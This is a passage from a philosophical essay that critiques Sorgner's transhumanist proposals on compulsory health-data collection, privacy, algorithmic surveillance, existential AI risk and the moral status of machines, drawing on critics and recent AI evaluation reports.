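In the book, Sorgner wants people to carry implanted radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which would help supply a central, government-controlled repository with comprehensive health data on each person. Algorithms would do the primary monitoring. Because Sorgner considers the potential for abuse enormous, people could look at the data only in exceptional circumstances and emergencies.

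In his 2026 essay, Sorgner keeps the European institution, the algorithms and the link to health insurance. He writes that he trusts a European political institution more than a profit-driven American company. He accepts that the result could be called a European social credit system, after the Chinese one, but prefers the name "data social contract". He sees the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as the main obstacle, and says it makes access to data enormously difficult.

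Sorgner mentions neither chips nor opting out in the essay, but he has not given up compulsion. In the interview, which refers to his 2026 book *Euro-Transhumanism*, he says that sharing biometric data "must become a civic duty" and that the EU must abandon the GDPR. In return, citizens would get full transparency and "positive freedoms", such as universal, highly personalised health care and access to the latest medical technology. He thus names positive freedom, the idea behind his remark that nobody is free without money. But his position is now harder to defend by negative freedom alone, since he asks people to accept coercion in exchange for benefits.

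### Privacy as protection from punishment

Sorgner thinks people could live with this much surveillance if they had less to fear from it. He gives little weight to the view that personal information is a kind of intellectual property. In his account, people value privacy because they fear sanctions from the law, institutions or other people's moral judgement. His examples of what people might hide for this reason are taking strong drugs, supporting euthanasia and living in a polyamorous relationship. If societies stopped punishing harmless conduct, people would have less to hide. He concludes that the norm of negative freedom matters most under total surveillance, because it makes inappropriate sanctions less likely.

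Blackford agrees that fear of sanctions explains privacy better than property does, but he thinks Sorgner underestimates how much privacy people need. He draws on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who pointed out that revealing facts about someone can harm them even if they have done nothing wrong. A person may want to conceal a suicide attempt, illiteracy or cancer because others might shun her. Sorgner could count shunning as a sanction, but a state cannot abolish it by repealing laws.

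Blackford also retells a case from the novelist Milan Kundera. After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, the police secretly recorded the writer Jan Procházka talking with a friend, and later broadcast the conversations to discredit him. This nearly worked at first, because in private people slander their friends, tell dirty jokes and try out ideas they would never defend in public. But the public gradually came to see the recording itself as the scandal. The damage to Procházka's reputation fits Sorgner's account. Kundera went further and concluded that a person can live freely only if others respect the difference between private and public life. Someone may not want strangers to hear her grieve or joke with a friend, even if she knows none of them will think less of her.

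Timing is a further difficulty, because Blackford expects surveillance technology to spread quickly and tolerance to spread slowly and unevenly, if at all. He points to public shaming campaigns and to the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end constitutional protection of abortion. The abortion decision suggests that even if Europe became very tolerant first, records of lawful conduct could still cause problems later, since they don't disappear when the law changes. Sorgner holds that values are always changing, so he has particular reason to worry about what a later government might punish.

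In his reply, Sorgner denies that he underestimates privacy. He writes that he is "extremely hesitant about sharing my own digital data" at present, mainly because the benefits go to the owners of large technology companies and there is no infrastructure for using the data democratically. He adds that a European institution would bring enormous dangers of its own, since voters might elect authoritarian politicians who use the data for themselves. These possibilities terrify him, he says, but he still considers the institution the best available solution.

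Sorgner is not being hypocritical, because he objects to sharing data under arrangements that he wants to replace. But he can withhold some of his data from technology companies because he distrusts them. Under his scheme, someone who distrusted the European institution just as much would not be able to withhold data from it.

### Trust in algorithms

Sorgner relies on algorithms to make the surveillance bearable, and he cites an experimental paper to suggest that people fear them less than they fear human observers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied how people use advice. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers measured the weight that each participant gave to the advice:

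weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight given to advice runs from 0, if the participant ignored it, to 1, if she adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a person in a photograph was. They all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. At those weights, a participant who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 if she thought the advice came from an algorithm, and to 149 if she thought it came from other people.

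The pattern held when 215 people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when 286 people predicted romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). In another experiment, with 403 participants, 88 per cent of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and another person's preferred the algorithm's, compared with 66 per cent of those choosing between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people.

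None of these participants was under surveillance. Blackford objects that being impressed by an algorithm's accuracy is different from entrusting it with sensitive information. An accurate algorithm might even be more frightening, if it can infer things a person has told nobody. He does think Sorgner's general idea has some merit, because it makes no sense to feel ashamed in front of a program without consciousness.

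In one experiment in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) had 157 students invent ideas for a theme park during a video call while either a research assistant or a supposed AI system monitored them. After three minutes the monitor told them they were not producing enough ideas. About 31 per cent of the students monitored by the AI criticised the surveillance, compared with 7 per cent of those monitored by the assistant. The AI group also produced fewer ideas when they went on to work alone, an average of 6.1 compared with 8.4. A second version with 117 participants, which made the two kinds of monitoring more alike, gave similar results, and participants monitored by the AI felt less autonomous.

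Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed their calls. People felt less autonomous under the algorithm when the purpose was to evaluate them, but the difference was not significant when the purpose was only to help them improve. They also cite a 2021 study by other researchers in which people accepted behaviour tracking more readily if an algorithm, rather than a person, gave them the feedback.

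Larger reviews also show no general preference for algorithms. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (a standardised difference of −0.21), which varied with context. According to MIT Sloan's (2025) summary, a separate meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment. The kind of health care Sorgner promises is highly personal, so it does not meet the second condition.

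Sorgner could use the call-centre result to argue that people will accept algorithms used only to look after their health. But this argument would hold only if the data were kept from anyone who wants to judge them. Blackford doubts that a government would restrict access for long, since the police could ask for the data to find murderers and later to watch people with suspect sympathies. Sorgner calls the algorithms "incorruptible" in the interview, but people decide what the algorithms search for and what happens to those they find.

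### Vaccination and the person who refuses

Sorgner compares the compulsory chip with compulsory vaccination. Both interfere with the body, and he thinks the law may require either only if the risks are minimal and the social benefits significant. He says both conditions hold for the chip and expects people to stop worrying about it once it becomes normal.

Sorgner's own reply to critics undermines the claim about risk. The implant may be safe, but the information it transmits is the main source of danger, and he calls the dangers of collecting such information enormous. Unlike a vaccination, the chip would also give the state a continuing view of a person's life. The benefits differ too. Researchers can test a vaccine before a government requires it, whereas nobody has yet shown that data from compulsory chips would extend the health span. An unvaccinated person may also infect someone else,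 while a person who withholds her data only fails to contribute to research that might help others. The prediction that people will get used to the chip doesn't justify it either, especially for Sorgner, who distrusts desires that come from custom.

Taxation is a better comparison because it does not depend on preventing harm. Blackford notes that even Mill accepted some duties to act for others, such as giving evidence in court and sharing in the common defence. Blackford concludes that contributing data could become a legitimate duty if firm regulation kept the dangers small. Sorgner's formula for freedom contains no such duties. To justify making the chip compulsory, he has to add a duty to contribute and specify its limits.

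Blackford tests this with someone whose drives take the form of a strong, persistent desire not to have the chip. Her wish is no stranger than wanting to lose a healthy leg, which Sorgner refuses to call insane. Blackford recognises that Sorgner could deny the chip is paternalistic because it serves everybody. That would answer the charge of paternalism, but requiring the chip would still override her drives and her morphological freedom. Sorgner's published reply to Blackford does not address the case.

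The answer would also threaten the freedoms he defends elsewhere. Under universal health insurance, almost anything a person does to her body can cost other people money. If a benefit to the common scheme is enough to justify forcing a chip into her arm, a government could use the same reasoning to forbid the amputation. Sorgner needs a limit on how far a government can control someone's body for the common good. He could exempt people from the implant and collect data from medical records instead, but he would have to accept some gaps.

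### Misuse and feasibility

Umbrello thinks the danger lies in the infrastructure itself. He accuses Sorgner of treating technologies as neutral tools that people can use well or badly. In Umbrello's view, a technology's design makes some uses easier and others harder, and a system is difficult to remove once a society depends on it. He cites a 2022 heatwave in Colorado, when the energy company Xcel stopped customers who had joined a rewards programme from turning up the cooling on their own smart thermostats.

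Umbrello also compares Sorgner's reasoning with that of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. Documents released under freedom-of-information law described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI and treated American habits and regulations as obstacles to catching up with China. Umbrello sees the same inference in both, that we must do it because China does. Sorgner adds that Europe should do it democratically, but a database built for health insurance would also suit a government that wanted a police state.

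Sorgner replies that he does not regard technology as neutral. He accepts that comprehensive collection makes authoritarian abuse more likely, but says that abuse is not inevitable and that democratic use remains possible in the right culture. He sees no other practical way for Europe to keep its quality of life and social security. He defends imitating China by arguing that other countries were right to copy smallpox vaccination because it worked. That is a good reason to copy policies with proven benefits, but he has not yet shown that China's data collection benefits health.

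After these concessions, the two disagree mainly about whether the gain is worth the risk. Umbrello's warning could also apply to tax records and population registers, which democracies already keep. But Sorgner wants far more information in one place, and public systems do acquire new purposes. EDRi, a European digital rights network, argues in *What's behind the EU's digitalisation push?* that the infrastructure for COVID certificates became the blueprint for the EU's digital identity wallet, which the EU intends to link to driving licences, prescriptions and bank accounts.

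Fuller, in *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, doubts that anyone could run the system. He reads Sorgner as wanting a "welfare superstate" that processes as much data as China does but provides customised health care and protects privacy. He finds the administrative skill required "incredibly utopian" and complains that Sorgner doesn't explain how it might come about. He recommends two precedents: the 1920s debate about whether socialist planners could calculate what an economy needs, and Project Cybersyn, the cybernetician Stafford Beer's 1970s attempt to help manage Chile's economy by computer.

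Sorgner answers that the idea cannot be utopian because China has already built a comparable infrastructure. He adds that cultures can change fast, citing Germany's move from totalitarianism to liberal democracy and the way countries went from decriminalising homosexual acts to allowing same-sex marriage within about sixty years. In the 2026 essay he calls his plan a vision, by which he means something achievable on the basis of science.

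China's example shows that a state can collect a great deal of data, but not that it can do so while keeping officials away from the data and letting citizens control the institution, which Fuller finds hard to imagine. The German example also weakens Sorgner's case, because Germany went from democracy to dictatorship within a few months in 1933. If political cultures can change that quickly, Europe might have little time to destroy the data before the wrong people obtained them.

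### The European Health Data Space

The EU has chosen a different way to make health data available for research. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025, sets common rules for sharing electronic health records across borders and for their "secondary use" in research, policy and innovation. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will need a permit from a public body and will work in secure computing environments, with data that do not directly identify anyone. They may not use the data for advertising or to set a person's insurance premiums.

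It also gives people the right to opt out of secondary use at any time, without explanation, and to reverse that choice later. Member states may make exceptions for important public purposes, such as responding to serious health threats, under strict conditions. Nobody has to accept an implant. Users of the data pay fees tied to the cost of providing it, so the scheme does not fund health insurance.

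EDRi criticises the Health Data Space as part of a push towards surveillance and control, while Sorgner would presumably think it collects too little. Europe does not have to choose between locking health data away and making everyone contribute, which matters for his argument. His claim that opt-outs make data useless will also become easier to test once researchers can see how many people opt out and which illnesses go missing from the records.

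## Artificial intelligence, catastrophic risk and moral status

Sorgner's worry about digital data is that people might misuse it. In his comments on *On Transhumanism*, Nyholm raised a different danger when he asked what Sorgner would say about advanced AI and other powerful technologies "that might potentially slip out of our control".

Nyholm was thinking of Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu's argument that human moral emotions evolved for life in small groups and are badly suited to a world with climate change and technologies that people do not properly control. They conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to make people behave better. Sorgner rejects this because a programme fast enough to prevent extinction would have to override the will of individuals worldwide. Nyholm shares that concern, but he observes that Sorgner attacks the conclusion and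 says much less about the dangers that led to it.

Nyholm adds that an AI system does not have to be superintelligent to threaten humanity. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to report this to his superiors so that they could prepare to retaliate. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol, which may have prevented a nuclear war.

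### Sorgner's answer in 2022

Sorgner replied around January 2022. He recounted Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which defeats humans in a struggle for energy and materials. He found this scary but thought strong AI, which would have all human capabilities, was far off. The systems he knew were specialised, such as Deep Blue for chess and AlphaGo for Go. He saw two main routes to something more dangerous: a brain-computer interface that sets off an intelligence explosion, or an algorithm that starts to evolve without human intervention. Both seemed distant to him, but he warned against underestimating AI, since digital technology had transformed daily life in "the blink of an eye".

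Sorgner thought specialised AI could cause harm. A trading algorithm built to maximise profit might buy so much Ethiopian wheat that prices rise and people starve. But it could not kill the majority of a species, which is his test for an existential threat. He thought an engineered virus might do so more efficiently, if it were as infectious as the omicron variant of the coronavirus and as deadly as Ebola. He wrote that such a virus would not be very difficult to create with genome editing.

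With the wheat example, Sorgner in effect concedes much of Nyholm's point, because the algorithm kills people without having any other abilities or any intent to harm them. He does not discuss the Petrov case, which is harder for him. The Soviet system was no more general than a chess program, yet the war it nearly started could have killed far more people than a famine in one country. Sorgner also treats AI and the virus as separate threats, although an AI that helps biologists design medicines might also help someone design a pathogen. That link is harder to overlook given his 2026 essay, in which he expects AI's "immense power" to produce breakthroughs when combined with biotechnology.

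### The political rule

Sorgner concludes that political institutions need to investigate existential threats, whether humans cause them or not. He argues that they must always balance prevention against negative freedom, equality and solidarity, and must not create a totalitarian and paternalistic state "whose prime goal is to avoid the coming about of existential threats". He adds that there is already a great deal of suffering that people could and should deal with now.

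This rule does not depend on Sorgner's forecast, so a government could accept it and still consider AI much more dangerous than he does. It is less clear whether he regards totalitarianism as a very great harm that an extreme danger could justify, or as something no danger could justify. In the passage about the Third Reich that Nyholm quotes, Sorgner writes that such movements "must be avoided at all costs". Taken literally, this would rank avoiding dictatorship above the survival of the species, though extinction would leave nobody to be free. A more plausible reading is that he gives avoiding dictatorship enormous but not absolute weight, partly because rulers who take emergency powers tend to keep them.

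### What people owe to the future

Sorgner explains who should care about later generations in his exchange with Garasic. In *Some of the Critical Aspects of Sorgner's "On Transhumanism"*, Garasic asks how Sorgner can reconcile longer human lives with care for the environment. He discusses companies such as Ambrosia, an American start-up that gave paying customers plasma from young donors in the hope of slowing ageing. In such projects he sees a conflict between an individual who wants to live longer and a community that includes people not yet born. He draws on John Locke, who thought a person could take property from nature only where "enough and as good" remained for others. Garasic also reports Robert Nozick's objection that nobody can say who these others are if they include the unborn.

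Sorgner avoids Nozick's difficulty by denying that individuals owe the unborn anything, since he thinks nobody can harm a person who does not yet exist. He leaves their care to the state, which cannot continue without future people and may regulate to protect the conditions they will live in.

Sorgner expects that dealing with environmental risks will require little coercion. He cites Max Roser for the finding that birth rates fall as health and education improve, and infers that the world's population will never reach twelve billion. He expects new technology to deal with global warming. This forecast has no obvious counterpart for AI, because richer families choose to have fewer children, while wealth gives AI companies the means to build more powerful systems.

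Sorgner does not apply his account of the state to AI, but it gives governments a non-paternalistic reason to regulate dangerous systems. An official who stops a company from releasing such a system is protecting other people and the continuity of the state, rather than the company from its own choices. If the victims would be people now alive, the harm principle is enough to justify stopping the release. The state's interest in continuity matters more for slow dangers whose victims have not been born, because Sorgner does not think anyone can harm them yet.

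However, a state's interest in its own survival may also lead it to build dangerous AI. In his 2026 essay, Sorgner agrees with Alexander Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, that liberal democracies must be able to defend themselves militarily, and he notes that AI is becoming more important in armed conflict. He rejects the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's charge that Karp's programme amounts to techno-fascism. One can want both a strong defence and strict limits on automated weapons, but a state's interest in survival does not by itself provide those limits, since the Soviet warning system was also meant to protect a state.

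### A forecast that events have overtaken

The rule has held up better than the forecast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take human testers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months, or increasing eightfold in a year. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. A model that can attempt such a wide range of work is very different from a chess program.

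AI has also begun to speed up its own development, which bears on Sorgner's second route to danger. Newsroom America summarises the finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Human researchers are still involved, so this is not yet the independent evolution Sorgner described, but it is no longer reasonable to treat such evolution as a remote possibility.

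AI models are still weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America also reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This supports Sorgner's view that AI does not yet match every human ability, but it supports his view of the risk only if a dangerous system would need all of those abilities.

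In his 2026 essay, Sorgner repeats that it is "highly implausible" to regard AI as an existential risk, because he assumes that this would require strong AI or superintelligence in the near future. Strong AI, he argues, would need emotional, musical and athletic intelligence, as well as consciousness and intentionality, by which he seems to mean having aims of one's own. He would begin to suspect digital intentionality only if a self-driving car decided to go to the North Sea to enjoy the air. He adds that there is not even digital life at present, since computer viruses have no metabolism.

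A machine could be dangerous even if these points show that no machine has a mind like a human one. Bostrom's paper-clip maker does not hate anybody, and Sorgner's own wheat-trading algorithm could cause a famine without having feelings. Sorgner says that people who view AI as an existential threat must expect a superintelligence to treat humans as enemies and try to destroy them or put them in a zoo. Bostrom's example, which Sorgner described accurately in 2022, does not depend on that expectation.

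His appeal to history is no stronger. To show how far away digital intentionality must be, he lists the origin of life about three and a half billion years ago, the last common ancestors of humans and great apes about six million years ago, the first writing around 3400 BCE and the iPhone in 2007. But the intervals between these events become much shorter, and engineers can test and copy a design without waiting for natural selection.

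Sorgner suspects that classic transhumanists, such as Bostrom's followers in Silicon Valley, talk about existential risk partly to distract people from the question of who owns and stores digital data. Some may, but a speaker's motive does not determine how large a risk is. Nyholm, who is not sure he would call himself a transhumanist, raised the same issue.

### Applying the rule to a nearer risk

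Even an improbable catastrophe can be worth guarding against. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that would kill eight billion people means an expected eight million deaths. Sorgner's rule allows a government to impose more restrictions to reduce a risk as its estimated probability rises. If disaster could come within a few years, most of the people it would kill are already alive and able to suffer, so his distinction between present suffering and future people becomes a reason for prevention.

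His rule first requires investigation, and an institution cannot investigate much without information. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, yet the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A public authority that needed a company's permission would face the same obstacle. Sorgner would require ordinary citizens to hand over their health data for the common good, so it would be odd for him to object in principle to making AI companies show their safety evidence to a regulator.

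Sorgner also has a useful precedent in medicine. In his replies to critics, he says he trusts new drugs because they must pass many tests before approval. A similar requirement for the most powerful AI systems would restrict a small number of companies and leave almost everyone else free. It would also be easier to defend on his principles than drug approval is, because drug approval can stop a competent patient from taking a risk with her own body. By contrast, his rule counts heavily against monitoring everyone's computer use for dangerous projects and against compulsory moral enhancement. Some ethicists proposed compulsory moral enhancement during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Garasic asked whether the pandemic had changed Sorgner's mind. Sorgner does not answer this in his published reply.

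He also has not said how he would regulate AI in practice. In the 2026 essay, he criticises the GDPR for restricting access to data but does not mention the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that places stricter duties on riskier AI systems. Because the GDPR is a privacy law, his criticism of it does not show what he thinks of the AI Act's safety rules.

### Which machines could matter morally?

Consciousness matters much more to whether an AI could itself deserve moral respect. Sorgner bases such respect on the capacity to suffer. The greater an entity's capacity, the more respect it deserves, and he thinks sufficiently developed embodied AIs could qualify. He separates personhood from membership of the human species and allows for degrees of it, so some animals may be persons and some human beings may not be. To illustrate, Sorgner imagines a choice between saving two humans and a chimpanzee, and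 saving one human, a cockroach and a tree. He chooses the first group because he considers the suffering of a cockroach or a tree negligible by comparison.

Sorgner admits that nobody has a reliable empirical way to measure the capacity to suffer. This is especially difficult with AI, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any, while an injured animal's behaviour and nervous system give some evidence of pain. It is also unclear why the AI must be embodied. Sorgner regards mind and body as one thing, so he may think that suffering needs a body. But if a program without a body could suffer, his criterion would require people to respect it.

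He gives devices a different kind of status. He thinks a person has no clear borders, because upbringing, language and technology keep changing her, and he suggests that her smartphone or avatar may be part of her personhood. The phone does not suffer, so it can deserve respect only because of its owner. On this view, destroying it might be closer to injuring her than to damaging her property.

The suggestion creates a problem for his data policy. If a woman's phone is part of her person, a state that compels her to share its contents intrudes on her person, much as it would with an implanted chip. Collecting data from devices would then not easily avoid the objection about her body.

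### Silicon-based life

Fuller thinks Sorgner is too attached to biology and calls Sorgner's position "bioconservative" and "cishuman", his word for the idea that only someone born a member of *Homo sapiens* can count as human. Many of the people who revived transhumanism in the 1990s hoped to move human minds from carbon-based bodies to silicon. Fuller says Sorgner dismisses this hope by treating the current scientific consensus as a fixed limit on what is possible, although science has repeatedly moved that limit.

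Sorgner replies that he has never ruled out silicon-based persons, whether they develop from humans or from algorithms, but considers them unlikely in the near future. He argues that he can only base his philosophy on current science, and that predictions about the world in a hundred years belong to futurology. He also rejects the word "cishuman" because he leaves open whether posthumans will belong to the human species.

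Sorgner is right that nobody can base a policy on discoveries that have not been made. But by the same standard he must revise his forecast when current evidence changes. METR's measurements are current evidence about what AI can do, but not evidence that it can feel, so he could accept that AI has become much more dangerous and still doubt that silicon-based persons are near.

Fuller also accuses Sorgner of ignoring "cyborg rights". Fuller's example is Neil Harbisson, an artist with an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound, who campaigns for these rights as distinct from human rights. Sorgner answers that his ethics has always included people like Harbisson. Sorgner's criterion, the capacity to suffer, supports this answer, because Harbisson can suffer whichever species he identifies with. Morphological freedom also protects his choice to keep the antenna, and it would protect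 someone who wanted to move her mind to silicon, if that ever became possible. Sorgner's preference for carbon is a prediction about technology, so it gives him no ground for forbidding her to try.
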